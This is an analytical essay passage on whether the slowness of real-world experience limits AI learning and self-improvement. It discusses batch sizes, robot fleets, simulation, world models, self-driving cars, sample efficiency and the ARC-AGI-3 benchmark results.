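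Later work changes how researchers should measure the critical batch size, but returns from larger batches still diminish. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, restarted the training of two language models from various points with different batch sizes. They found that the noise scale underestimated the critical batch size by several orders of magnitude. The critical size began near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at about 4,096 documents. They also trained a model with small batches that they enlarged during training, which took 43% fewer steps and gave a slightly better result. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) finds that the critical size grows with the amount of training data but hardly at all with the size of the model.

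Suppose a robot policy needs at least 10,000 training steps, and each step needs fresh experience that takes an hour to collect. Training would then take at least 417 days, however many robots took part. But a learner can often take several steps using the same data, so not every step has to wait for new experience. *Limite 1B* (2026), which describes training a small language model, reports getting more updates from one group of attempts by dividing it into smaller batches. Reuse has limits, because old data comes from an older policy and gradually becomes less relevant. Still, the critical batch size mostly limits how well training uses computers, and the number of rounds of data collection is a better guide to how long slow experience takes.

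Another limit of large batches is that they remove only random error. Many reinforcement learning systems use a critic, a network that estimates how well an attempt will turn out before the outcome is known. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) explains that a critic can make small batches more effective, but an imperfect one can also push learning in a wrong direction, which larger batches cannot correct. This matters when experience is slow because an early estimate is the obvious substitute for a late outcome. If a blood test is a poor guide to whether patients will live longer, testing a million patients reduces the random error in the results but doesn't make the test a better guide to survival.

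### Pooling experience between copies

Parallel agents must share what they find to learn as one. Copies of a digital agent can do this in several ways, whereas a person who learns to ride a bicycle can't transfer the skill to anyone else. The copies can send recordings of their attempts to a common store. A single program trains a shared network on these recordings and can send every copy the new weights, which are the numbers that hold what the network has learned. Language-model agents can also write notes for other copies to read before they act.

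Each way of sharing experience has a drawback. Recordings preserve the most detail but are bulky. In one robot project described below, a single attempt at packing a phone takes up 1.58 gigabytes. Weights spread a skill without the recordings, but they contain only what training extracted. Notes are compact and people can check them, but they leave out whatever the writer failed to notice or could not put into words, which is a serious problem for physical skills such as grip.

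Sharing also helps less when copies have similar experiences. A thousand agents that make the same mistake in the same situation learn little more than one would. According to *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2025), adding simulated environments eventually stops reducing training time if they all restart at the same moment, because their data is too similar. With staggered restarts, training time kept falling as the number of environments grew past 6,000.

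### Robot fleets

Robots offer the most direct test of whether learning in parallel can make up for slow physical experience. In 2016 Google had a group of robot arms practise grasping objects and trained one network on all their attempts. In a later system, QT-Opt, robots kept collecting grasps while a central program trained on the stored results. These early projects mostly taught short tasks from scratch. Current fleets start with a network that has already learned from human demonstrations and use their own experience to make it reliable.

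Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, trained one policy on 16 two-armed robots doing eight tasks, including restocking shop shelves, making cocktails and brewing tea. The robots worked for four hours and collected about 60 robot-hours of experience, with people correcting them when necessary. A central program trained the policy on the robots' pooled attempts and sent them an updated version every 50 training steps. The average score reached 95%. On the four long tasks, which take three to five minutes each, it reached 91%, compared with 68% for a policy trained only on demonstrations. The long-task scores include partial credit for incomplete runs.

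*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), the largest experiment, trained 96 robots for about seven working hours to put a manual, a cable, a charger, a case and a phone into a box and close it. The robots made 9,834 attempts in 660 robot-hours, which would have taken one robot almost four weeks of continuous work. The success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, measured on two robots that had not taken part in the training. People operating the robots remotely succeeded 75% of the time.

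The same project also varied the number of robots while keeping each robot's data collection time the same, and here higher throughput clearly did make up for slow experience. The failure rate was 13.3% with 16 robots and 1.7% with six times as many. With only eight robots, the policy ended up worse than it had started, perhaps because there were too few successful attempts to cover the situations in which it failed.

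How much experience the fleet collects also depends on whether the robots wait for one another. The researchers estimate that the fleet would have collected only 33% as many attempts if every policy update had waited for one attempt from each working robot. A typical robot needed 4.1 minutes for an attempt and the pause after it, but a round would have taken 9.3 minutes because the slowest robot sets its length. Letting each robot work at its own pace avoids this loss but does not make any attempt shorter.

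Updating a shared policy more often doesn't always help. In tests with 16 robots, sending out a new policy every 500 training steps gave 86.7% success. With updates every 100 steps, success was only 75.0%, perhaps because the robots gathered too little experience with each version before the next one replaced it. With updates every 1,500 steps, it was 80.0%, probably because the robots spent too long using an outdated policy.

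People also had to judge whether each attempt had succeeded and put the objects back afterwards. The fleet finished 24 attempts a minute, so someone had to do this every two and a half seconds on average. A fleet ten times as large would need ten times as many people, or machines that can do the same work.

The main reason for caution is that packing a phone takes only two or three minutes. Each robot made about 100 attempts during the day, so improved policies could return to the fleet and generate new data many times. If each attempt took six months, 100 successive attempts would take 50 years. The robots might need far fewer rounds, but the experiment did not measure the minimum. This makes it strong evidence that more agents can replace more hours of practice, but weak evidence that they can do so when results take a long time to arrive.

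### Is insight serial?

So far the agents have known roughly what to try. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, argues that when a task is really new, the limit is the chain of insights it requires, and that adding agents does not shorten the chain. Liang's model treats a task as *E* decisions, of which a fraction *ν* are novel, meaning that the AI cannot predict what the person in charge wants. The person has to specify the novel decisions, check the output, correct errors and divide up the work. If each of these costs a fixed amount per decision, total human effort is

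*H* = (*ν* + *c*ᵥ + *c*꜀ + *c*_d) × *E*

where the three *c* terms are the costs of checking, correcting and dividing. Better AI makes the numbers in the bracket smaller, but a task twice as large still takes twice the effort.

Liang compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a fraction *p* of the work can be divided among *N* processors and the rest has to happen in sequence, the speed-up is 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*). Suppose 90% of scientific work is routine and can be divided, while the remaining 10% is a chain of insights. A hundred agents would then make science about 9.2 times as fast. Even infinitely many would make it only ten times as fast, so a century of progress would take at least a decade.

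Liang applies the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement. New AI designs and training methods would depend on a series of insights, each of which requires understanding the one before, so thinking faster would help but running more copies would not. A system that thinks a hundred times as fast as a human researcher could reach insights that would take the researcher a year in under four days.

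However, the model does not establish that insight is serial. It assumes that the decisions in a task are approximately independent, and many agents can make independent decisions at once. The equation describes how total effort grows, not how much of that effort has to happen in sequence. When Liang models a team of people who each work with AI, dividing the task saves time, and with the best team size the time needed grows only as √*E*. The serial chain is a separate claim about how discovery works, and the 10% figure is an illustration, not a measurement.

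Parallel agents can also shorten the search for each insight. Suppose testing an idea takes a day and one idea in a thousand works. A single agent needs about 1,000 days on average. A thousand agents trying different ideas at random have a 63% chance of succeeding on the first day and need about 1.6 days on average. A million agents almost certainly succeed on the first day, but they still need that day to run the test. If a discovery requires ten such insights in sequence, more agents can reduce the total from about 27 years to ten days, and only faster thinking or testing can shorten it further. Liang objects that if parallelism helped, AI companies would already have moved thousands of researchers onto their hardest problems. But researchers are expensive and hard to coordinate, so companies might not move them even if it would save time.

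The evidence Liang cites mostly concerns people using AI tools. In a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on their own projects when they could use AI. Liang attributes this to the novelty of the work, but acknowledges that coding agents have improved substantially since the trial, which used tools from early to mid 2025. A follow-up trial had difficulties because programmers refused to work without AI.

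Liang also describes what would make the model fail. If an AI learned during a task, so that fewer and fewer decisions were new to it, the effort of specifying them could grow as slowly as log *E*. Where a program can check the answer, as with mathematical proofs, much of the checking takes no human effort. The model also doesn't cover an AI that chooses its own goals. Fully automated AI research would probably meet some of these conditions, so we can infer little from the limit on human effort about how fast it could go.

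A narrower but still important version of the argument applies to discoveries that depend on earlier ones. For these, the number of agents matters less than the time each step takes. Faster thinking shortens only the part of a step spent thinking. Liang leaves physical delays, such as clinical trials, out of the model and treats them as adding to the time it describes.

If researchers in the earlier example also need six months of thought before each of the five six-month rounds, the whole process takes five years. If AI does the thinking a hundred times as fast, the thinking takes nine days in total, but the waiting still takes two and a half years, so the process is only about twice as fast. To speed it up further, the AI would have to use its faster thinking to reduce the number of rounds, by choosing better experiments or learning more from each result.

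## Can simulation replace experience of the real world?

Simulation can replace most real practice for skills that depend on well-understood physics, such as walking. It can't replace experience that would reveal something its makers didn't build in and its data didn't contain, and developers still have to check the results in the real world. Still, simulation weakens the argument that real-world time limits AI self-improvement more than extra agents do, because it can shorten the wait for results.

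A simulator is a program that calculates what an action would lead to. In the heating example, the agent has to wait ten minutes to see how the heater affects a real room. Given the room's size, its insulation and the heater's power, a program can calculate the same change in perhaps a millionth of a second. An evening of six hours has 36 such steps, so a whole winter of evenings takes a few thousandths of a second to calculate. The computer can also simulate thousands of rooms at once. Simulation can therefore both shorten the feedback delay and raise throughput.

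How much time simulation saves depends on how hard the physics is to calculate. Heat flow is easy to calculate, but the contact between fingers and an object is much harder, and a single simulated robot hand may run no faster than a real one.

### Centuries of practice in weeks

The best-known results come mostly from running many copies of a simulation at once, not from running each copy faster. OpenAI Five, a program that plays the team video game Dota 2, beat the world champions in April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman et al., 2019) reports that OpenAI Five's training games ran at about half normal speed because the computers could then run slightly more than twice as many at once. The program still gathered roughly 40,000 years of play in 180 days of training, or about 220 years a day.

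At that speed a game could take up to two hours. The machines sent in data about once a minute during games, and the reward function rewarded early signs of success, such as collecting resources. If the program had learned only from finished games played with its latest policy, it could have updated that policy only once every two hours. Berner and colleagues found that data only a few minutes out of date slowed learning considerably.

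Much of the project's time also went into developing the training setup. The whole effort took ten months, but a second agent trained with the final setup needed only two months and won over 98% of its games against the first.

AlphaStar, a program for the strategy game StarCraft II, began by imitating human games and then improved by playing against versions of itself. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), each agent experienced up to 200 years of play in 14 days, and the program beat two professional players 5–0. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that a later version ranked above 99.8% of rated human players.

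OpenAI also trained a robot hand entirely in simulation to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) reports a total of about 13,000 years of simulated practice, collected over several months on 920 machines with 32 processor cores each.

Since then, simulators that run on graphics processors (GPUs) have made this kind of training much faster. In Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues' *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on stairs and rough ground in under twenty, using one GPU. Earlier projects had needed 12 to 120 hours for comparable skills. The policies then worked on a real robot.

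| System | Simulated practice | Training time | Practice per unit of training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | about 40,000 years | 180 days | about 81,000 times real time |
| Rubik's Cube hand | about 13,000 years | several months | tens of thousands of times |
| AlphaStar (per agent) | up to 200 years | 14 days | up to 5,200 times |
| Walking robot, rough ground | about 35 days | under 20 minutes | about 2,500 times |

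The figure of 35 days is an estimate. Rudin and colleagues trained about 4,000 simulated robots over 1,500 policy updates, and found that each robot needs about half a second of simulated walking per update. Each robot walks for about 12½ minutes during a training run of up to twenty minutes, which adds up to about 35 days across all the robots. Almost all of the gain comes from running many robots at once.

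The usual measure of a simulator's speed does not capture this distinction. *Isaac Lab* (2025), which describes a current GPU simulator, divides the number of simulated steps by the time spent on simulation and learning. By this measure, 4,000 robots at normal speed count the same as one robot at 4,000 times normal speed, although only the faster robot produces results sooner. The difference hardly matters for walking, because a robot that steps badly falls within seconds, but it would matter a great deal for a slow process such as farming.

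### The sim-to-real gap

Dota 2 and StarCraft are computer programs, so an agent can train in the same environment it will later play in. Robots trained in simulation usually perform worse in the real world than in simulation, a problem called the sim-to-real gap.

The gap between simulation and reality can be large. For the Rubik's Cube project, OpenAI trained a network to judge the cube's orientation from camera images, using only computer-generated pictures. When those pictures varied little, the network was off by about 4 degrees on generated pictures and 129 degrees on real ones, making it useless on a real robot. Developers have three main ways to reduce this gap.

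**Domain randomisation** means training in many randomly varied versions of the simulator, so that the real world looks like one more version. When OpenAI varied the lighting, materials and camera positions, the network's error rose to 6.5 degrees on generated pictures but fell to 7.8 degrees on real ones. Rudin and colleagues also varied ground friction, added noise to sensor readings, and pushed the simulated robots every ten seconds.

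How much the simulated environments vary affects how well a policy works on a real robot. In a simpler task, OpenAI's robot hand had to turn a block to a series of up to 50 target positions. When people chose the ranges of simulated properties such as friction and block size, the policy averaged 42.5 successes in simulation but only 2.7 on the real hand. OpenAI then had a program choose the ranges. It started with a single simulated environment based on measurements of the real robot, and widened the range of one property whenever the policy performed well at that range's current limit. After much longer training, the best policy averaged 46.7 successes in simulation and 32.0 on the real hand.

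This policy also had a memory, which probably helped it adapt to whichever version of the physics it was running in. In simulated tests with the cube, the hand took about 5.6 seconds to turn the whole cube over the first time and about 4 seconds after some practice. When the researchers erased the memory partway through, the hand slowed down again. A policy like this does some of its learning in the real world, but within seconds and without further training.

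**System identification** means measuring the real machine and adjusting the simulator to match. OpenAI sent the same commands to the real and simulated hands and tuned the simulator until the joints of both moved nearly the same way. Rudin and colleagues used a neural network to predict the force each command would produce, because their robot's motors were hard to describe with equations. Such adjustments can go out of date. When OpenAI reran an older block-turning policy after changing both the robot and the simulator, the policy averaged 4.0 successes on the real hand, down from 18.8.

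**Fine-tuning** means training further on real data after simulation. Training must again wait for physical results, but only in its last part. The fleet of phone-packing robots learned similarly, but its policy started from human demonstrations rather than a simulator.

These remedies did not make the Rubik's Cube hand reliable. With help from sensors inside the cube, the best policy completed half of a difficult scramble in six of ten attempts and the whole scramble in two of ten. Using cameras alone, it never completed the whole scramble. Simulation has worked much better for walking. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) used a single GPU to train humanoid robots to walk over rough ground and withstand pushes. They also used more GPUs to train policies that copy human movements, and a real robot then performed a dance lasting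 over two minutes.

Seo and colleagues explain that training speed matters even when training takes only hours, because developers have to repeat it. They train a policy, try it on a real robot, discover something the simulator got wrong, correct the simulator and train again, until the robot works reliably. If training takes 15 minutes and a test on the real robot takes an hour, each cycle takes 75 minutes. Even instant training would only reduce that to 60, so at this speed the real tests are the main limit on how quickly developers can repeat the cycle.

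### Learned world models

People write the rules of an ordinary simulator, whereas a world model learns them from data. This helps where nobody can write down the rules accurately, such as how cloth folds. A typical system that trains a policy with a world model repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts in its environment and stores what happened: the situation, the action and the situation that followed.
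2. A network learns from these records to predict the next situation from the current one and the action.
3. Starting from a stored situation, the policy chooses an action and the network predicts the result. The policy then acts on this prediction, and so on for *H* steps. The training program adds up the predicted rewards and adjusts the policy to increase the total.
4. The improved policy returns to the environment, where it reaches new situations and collects data on them.

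The imagined total in step 3 is usually

*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + … + *γ*ᴴ⁻¹*r*ₕ₋₁ + *γ*ᴴ*V*

where *r*₀, *r*₁ and so on are the predicted rewards, *γ* is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight, and *V* is a critic's estimate of everything that happens after the last imagined step.

The weakness of this method is that each prediction starts from the one before, errors included. Suppose the model adds an error of *ε* at each step, and the environment multiplies any existing error by *L*. After *H* steps the total error is

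*ε* × (1 + *L* + *L*² + … + *L*ᴴ⁻¹)

With an error of one millimetre per step, the total depends mostly on *L*:

| | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| *L* = 0.9 (errors fade) | 6.5 mm | 9.9 mm | 10 mm |
| *L* = 1 (errors persist) | 10 mm | 50 mm | 100 mm |
| *L* = 1.1 (errors grow) | 16 mm | 1.2 m | 138 m |

A heated room behaves like the first row, because a small temperature error fades as the room settles. A robot balancing on one leg behaves more like the last row, because a slight lean soon becomes a fall.

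Planning makes this worse because it favours plans that the model overrates. If a thousand plans are equally good in reality and the model's estimate of each is off by a random amount, typically about one point, the plan with the highest estimate will look about 3.2 points better than it is. With a million plans, the overestimate grows to about 4.9 points, so searching harder in a flawed model makes the chosen plan look better without improving it.

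Developers can limit both problems by having the model predict only a short time ahead and restart often from stored situations. In *XMimic and XSoma*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to walk on rough ground in 46 seconds on four GPUs. Their world model predicted only the robot's movement, and only 48 steps ahead, or about one second of walking. Exact formulas handled everything else, including the rewards and ground height. With a limit of 32 steps, the robot did not learn to avoid falling.

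On one GPU, the world model produced experience about 65 times as fast as the physics simulator that supplied its data. The system needed an eighth as many simulator steps to reach its target as Seo and colleagues' method. It also got there 12.3 times as fast, though it used four GPUs and their method used one. Bohlinger and Peters have so far tested their robots only in simulation, so the world model imitates another simulator, not the real world.

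They also describe what happens when a world model lacks relevant data. At first, all the robots that collected data added random variation to their actions, so the records contained no examples of the policy acting without it. After about 45 minutes of training, the policy without variation sank into a crouch and fell in up to 61% of test episodes. The fault disappeared when half of the robots acted without variation, which was an easy correction because the simulator could supply the missing data immediately. If the missing data were the effect of a fertiliser on next year's harvest, the same correction would take a year.

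World models can also handle longer tasks. In the video game Minecraft, an experienced player takes about 20 minutes to find a diamond and must first make a series of tools. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes Dreamer, the first program to find diamonds from scratch without human data or a designed sequence of lessons. Dreamer needed up to 100 million steps in the game, or about 58 days of play at normal speed.

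Its successor, Dreamer 4, found diamonds without playing the game during training. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes how a network with two billion parameters learned to predict the game from recorded play, and the agent then practised inside that network. It did substantially better than an earlier OpenAI agent that had also learned from recordings, using a hundredth of the data. It also beat agents that only imitated the recordings, so the practice inside the network helped. This is fairly strong evidence that some new skills don't need new experience, although the recordings had to contain enough information about how Minecraft works.

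Google DeepMind's Genie models generate environments that a user can move around in. In October, *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced a version with sound, more advanced physics and more natural human movement, and *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) opened it to subscribers the following month. It runs in real time, so one copy gives an agent feedback no faster than the real world would. Its main advantages for training would be variety, safety and the possibility of running many copies. According to gen-ai.news' *Google Deepmind's Genie 4 puts a modern spin on agent designs* (2026), Gemini models work in the background to keep the scene consistent, but longer sessions still contain visible faults. A buildup of prediction errors could explain these faults.

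### The case of self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are a good long-run test of simulation because their developers have had plenty of money and excellent simulators, and driving depends on mostly familiar physics. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009. By 2020, the company's cars had driven about 20 million miles on public roads and about 15 billion in simulation, or 750 simulated miles for every real one. In October 2020, more than eleven years after the project began, Waymo opened a driverless service to the general public, but only in part of the Phoenix area. It opened its San Francisco service to everyone in 2024.

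Waiting for feedback explains only part of this. The company also had to develop sensors, map cities and get permission from regulators. But simulated miles cannot fully substitute for real ones when the aim is to show that a car is safe. American drivers cause very roughly one death per 100 million miles. If a driverless car were exactly as dangerous, the chance of seeing no deaths in *n* miles would be about

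(1 − 1/100,000,000)ⁿ

Cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 5% chance of driving 300 million miles without a death. A company would therefore need about 300 million real miles without a death to be reasonably confident that its cars are safer than human drivers, 15 times what Waymo had driven by 2020. Fifteen billion simulated miles can't show whether the cars are safer, because the number of deaths in a simulator depends on how often its makers include a child running into the road or a mattress falling off a lorry, and on how they expect other drivers to react.

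More cars help a lot, since a crash gives immediate feedback. Ten thousand taxis that each drive 100 miles a day cover 300 million miles in ten months. But a major software update may change the death rate, and then the count has to start again. Developers also look at minor crashes and replay difficult situations in simulation, which is quicker but less conclusive.

The history of self-driving cars supports the premise that physical experience takes time, even with very good simulators, but it is less informative about self-improvement. Most of the real miles were needed because a mistake could kill someone on a public road. A company that trains robots in its own warehouse can tolerate many more failures, and an AI company could use a system internally long before it was safe enough for the public.

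### Can a simulator contain enough of the world?

Sutton's objection to simulation is more fundamental. The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry’s fix … is ‘a big mistake’* quotes him as saying that the world is infinitely complex and that any simulation of it is "microscopic". He also objects that somebody has to decide what artificial data to generate, which puts human judgement back into a process that was supposed to go beyond it. (His related doubts about simulating other people's minds raise separate problems.)

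The big world hypothesis makes this objection more precise. In a 2023 talk described by Amii (2023), an AI institute in Alberta, Javed proposed that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent cannot represent the best policy even with infinite data. A bigger computer may not solve this. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* argues that being part of the environment constrains an agent whatever its capacity.

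A simulator can reveal unknown consequences of the rules its makers put in, but it cannot reveal rules they don't know. The rules of Go fit on a page, yet by playing against itself AlphaZero discovered strategies that nobody had written into the program. But if nobody has measured how a new alloy behaves after ten years in seawater, a simulator can only extrapolate from what people know about other alloys, and a learned world model has the same problem. Sometimes people know the rules but the calculation takes too much computing power, as with the exact quantum behaviour of large molecules. Faster computers would help with such calculations, but they would not supply missing measurements.

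A practical reply is that a simulator only has to be accurate enough for the skill being trained. OpenAI matched its simulated Rubik's Cube to a real one only roughly, and the real robot hand trained in that simulator could still turn the cube. A walking robot does not need an accurate model of the weather or the stock market. Developers can correct the remaining errors with a little real data, as they do when they test a humanoid robot and adjust the simulator.

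This reply works well for most robot skills, because the physics is familiar and each real test is short. Simulation could also help with slower tasks. Suppose a plant breeder needs 20 growing seasons of six months each to develop a better crop. If simulation allows the breeder to reject most candidates before planting, three seasons might be enough, and the work would take 18 months instead of ten years. But running the simulator faster would not shorten those 18 months. The breeder also has to know that the simulator is accurate enough, and for a new kind of crop the only way to find out may be to wait for a harvest.

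The big world hypothesis also gives the brake argument only limited support. Even if no agent can find the best possible policy, one could still become far better than any person. The hypothesis implies that agents should keep learning from the world, but not that each lesson must take a long time. An agent that learns continually from stock prices or web traffic, for example, gets new data every second.

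### What Silver and Sutton are building now

Silver's and Sutton's companies now take different approaches to experience. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, wants to build a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge, from basic movement to major scientific ideas, through its own experience and without relying on human data. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* that the company raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation, and that three of the new cofounders worked on AlphaStar. Google Cloud is to supply the company with one of its largest clusters of NVIDIA's newest chips (Google Cloud, 2026).

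NVIDIA, which is developing the training system with Ineffable, describes the goal as preparing for models that learn "through simulation and experience". Writing for one of Ineffable's investors, Huang and Lin say in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the agent will learn "in a world built to teach it". This suggests that much of the experience will come from simulation, as it did for AlphaStar, although the agent could also learn from the physical world. A simulation can run as fast as the hardware allows, so the brake Silver described in 2025 would have little effect on that part of the learning.

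Sutton's Oak Lab depends more on real experience. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) describes the lab's goal as an agent that keeps learning in real time on about 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses. According to Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), Sutton's OaK design includes a world model and planning, but every part of the system keeps learning, so the model never becomes a fixed substitute for the world.

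Real-world time constraints would affect an agent of this kind more, because it has to live through events at the speed they happen. But if each agent ran on 20 watts, a million copies would need 20 megawatts, less than many data centres use, and could together gather more than 2,700 years of experience a day. Like any other parallel agents, they would still have to wait for slow results.

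## How much can an AI learn from little new experience?

An AI that learns more from each observation needs fewer observations, so it spends less time waiting for them. Robots can now learn some physical skills in about an hour, and the best language models learn an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than a typical person. Records of past events can also replace a lot of new experience. But no learner can answer a question from irrelevant data, and the relevant data sometimes takes years to appear.

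Sample efficiency describes how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. A more efficient learner needs fewer sequential trials, but it must still wait for their results unless it can work out the answer from what is already known, without any trials.

### Can thought replace experiment?

Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". In *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he imagines a smarter-than-human AI appearing on 12 February 2045 and says "not much" would happen the next day. He was replying to people who expected such an AI to work out within hours how proteins fold, order custom proteins by post, and have them assemble into a tiny machine two days later.

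Kelly objects that nobody could discover how cells age by reading every existing paper and thinking about it, because the papers don't contain enough data. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, no matter how clever their designer is. Physicists a thousand times as clever as today's would still need a particle collider. Kelly accepts that AI would speed up science, but he expects the physical world to often limit how fast it advances.

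Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about superintelligent AI, argues in the short story *That Alien Message* that people greatly underestimate how much a mind could learn from a little data. In the story, humanity has an average IQ of 140 and receives pictures from another universe, sent through flickering stars at one bit a second. Each picture contains about four million bits, and the next one arrives ten years later. After three pictures, physicists have a good theory of how objects move in the other universe, and the fourth adds little.

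Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He thinks an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading theory.

He also describes two limits. On average, one bit of data can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities. Twenty bits could therefore pick out one theory from a million, and 40 bits one from a trillion, so a picture of four million bits has far more than enough for either. The second limit, which matters more, is that a bit carries no information about anything it isn't correlated with.

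The computational physicist titotal argues in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* that the webcam frames don't contain the necessary information. Successive frames mostly repeat one another, so the 2,001st adds almost nothing. The frames also don't show that masses attract each other. If two 100-gram apples hung half a metre apart, their attraction would move each by only about a millionth of a millimetre in ten seconds, and a gentle breeze would push them billions of times harder. Evidence for general relativity came from a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit and from starlight bending near the Sun, neither of which the frames show.

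The problem is clearest when two theories predict exactly the same data. One theory is that the apple is in a room on Earth and gravity pulls it down. Another is that the room is inside a rocket far from any planet, and the floor is accelerating upwards at 9.8 metres per second per second. Both predict that the apple will reach the floor 1.2 metres below after half a second. The rule for updating beliefs is

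odds after the data = odds before × (probability of the data under theory 1 ÷ probability under theory 2)

Here the fraction is 1, so if the AI started out thinking that Earth was ten times as likely as the rocket, it will still think so after a million frames. The AI could improve its starting odds by thinking more, for example by working out which theory is simpler, but that may not settle much. In the comments under titotal's essay, readers disagreed about whether Newton's theory of gravity is simpler than Einstein's.

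Thought is more useful for choosing what to observe next. Suppose the AI knows that the Earth attracts things, but not whether the attraction weakens with the square or the cube of distance. For an apple falling two metres, the two laws' predictions differ by less than a thousandth of a millimetre. But the Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as the apple is, so it would fall 4.9 metres towards the Earth in a minute under the square law and only 8 centimetres under the cube law. The AI could therefore settle the question quickly by measuring the Moon's motion instead of watching more apples. But if two theories about a drug disagree only about what happens after five years, even the best experiment takes five years.

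Kelly and titotal are therefore right that thought can't replace observation, and Yudkowsky is probably right that people learn far less from their data than they could. Kelly goes too far in concluding that readers can "relax" about a sudden explosion in AI progress, because that conclusion depends on how many slow experiments an AI would need. As titotal notes, a real AI would also know far more than it could learn from a few frames of video.

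### How quickly can machines learn new skills?

Sample efficiency has improved enough that some robots can learn to walk from an hour or less of real-world practice. In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) put a four-legged robot on its back and had it learn with a world model but no simulator. Within an hour, it learned to roll over, stand up and walk. The researchers then began pushing it, and within ten minutes it learned to withstand the pushes or get back up. In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) taught a similar robot to walk in about 20 minutes without a world model. The simulated robots that Rudin and colleagues trained needed about 35 days of combined practice, 2,500 times as much as the 20-minute robot, although they also learned to climb stairs.

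More delicate skills take a little longer. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) taught robot arms tasks such as fitting computer parts together and flipping an object in a pan. The arms succeeded almost every time after one to two and a half hours of practice, but people first demonstrated each task and corrected mistakes during practice.

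These robots get feedback within seconds, so they still gain a lot of experience in an hour. Games allow a more exact comparison with people, because a program can count every action. Chollet (2026) introduced ARC-AGI-3, a set of games in which the player sees a grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, and has to discover the rules and goals. To score 100%, an AI has to complete every level with no more actions than a human baseline. People can solve all of the games, but when the test came out in March 2026, the leading AI systems scored below 1%.

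AI scores then rose very quickly. Zeng, Wang and colleagues give the best verified scores up to July in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. In September, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, published a much higher result in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal (2026) reports the December scores in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | With earlier reasoning kept |
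|---|---|---|---|
| March | best model at launch | 0.51% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The last column shows results when a model could also keep its earlier reasoning. This raises scores a lot, as OpenAI had already found in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), so some of the low scores probably reflected forgetting rather than slow learning. The human baseline has also changed. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, it was originally the second-best human result, which depended too much on luck. By September it was the median among people who finished the level, so the earliest scores may be somewhat lower than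 they would be under the later baseline.

When its earlier reasoning was kept, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer on average. Once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected AI to need much more exploration than people even in games it could solve. Astra recorded where objects were and how they interacted in its own compact notation, and planned long series of moves from these notes. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, so Astra in effect used a lot of computation to reduce the experience it needed.

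This is strong evidence that an AI can learn something new from very little interaction, but needing fewer actions only reduces the time proportionally. If a person needs 40 actions to finish a level and each action takes six months to show its effect, the level takes 20 years. With 52% fewer actions, it still takes almost ten years.

The games are also deterministic (the same action in the same situation always has the same result), so one try can be enough to reveal a rule. Much of the real world is noisier. For example, if 50% of patients recover without a drug and 60% recover with it, a trial needs about 400 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. A cleverer learner could reduce that number by measuring something less noisy than recovery, but it still can't learn much from one patient.

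### Recorded experience

An AI can gain experience from records of past events. The outcomes have already happened, so the AI doesn't have to wait for feedback.

Hurricane forecasting shows how valuable a stock of past records can be. Google DeepMind trained its model on decades of past weather, including records of nearly 5,000 tropical cyclones from 45 years. Watching all of those storms would take a forecaster 45 years, but the model could learn from them in a single training run. Michael Lowry's "The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition" (September 2026) compares its forecasts with the official ones from the US National Hurricane Center. In the 2026 season up to 6 September, the model predicted storms' paths more accurately, by up to 30% for forecasts five days ahead, and predicted their strength about as well.

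Protein folding, one of the problems in Kelly's essay, is a similar case. DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict protein shapes from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over roughly half a century. Kelly was right that the experiments were necessary, but laboratories had already done them by the time AI was good enough to use the results.

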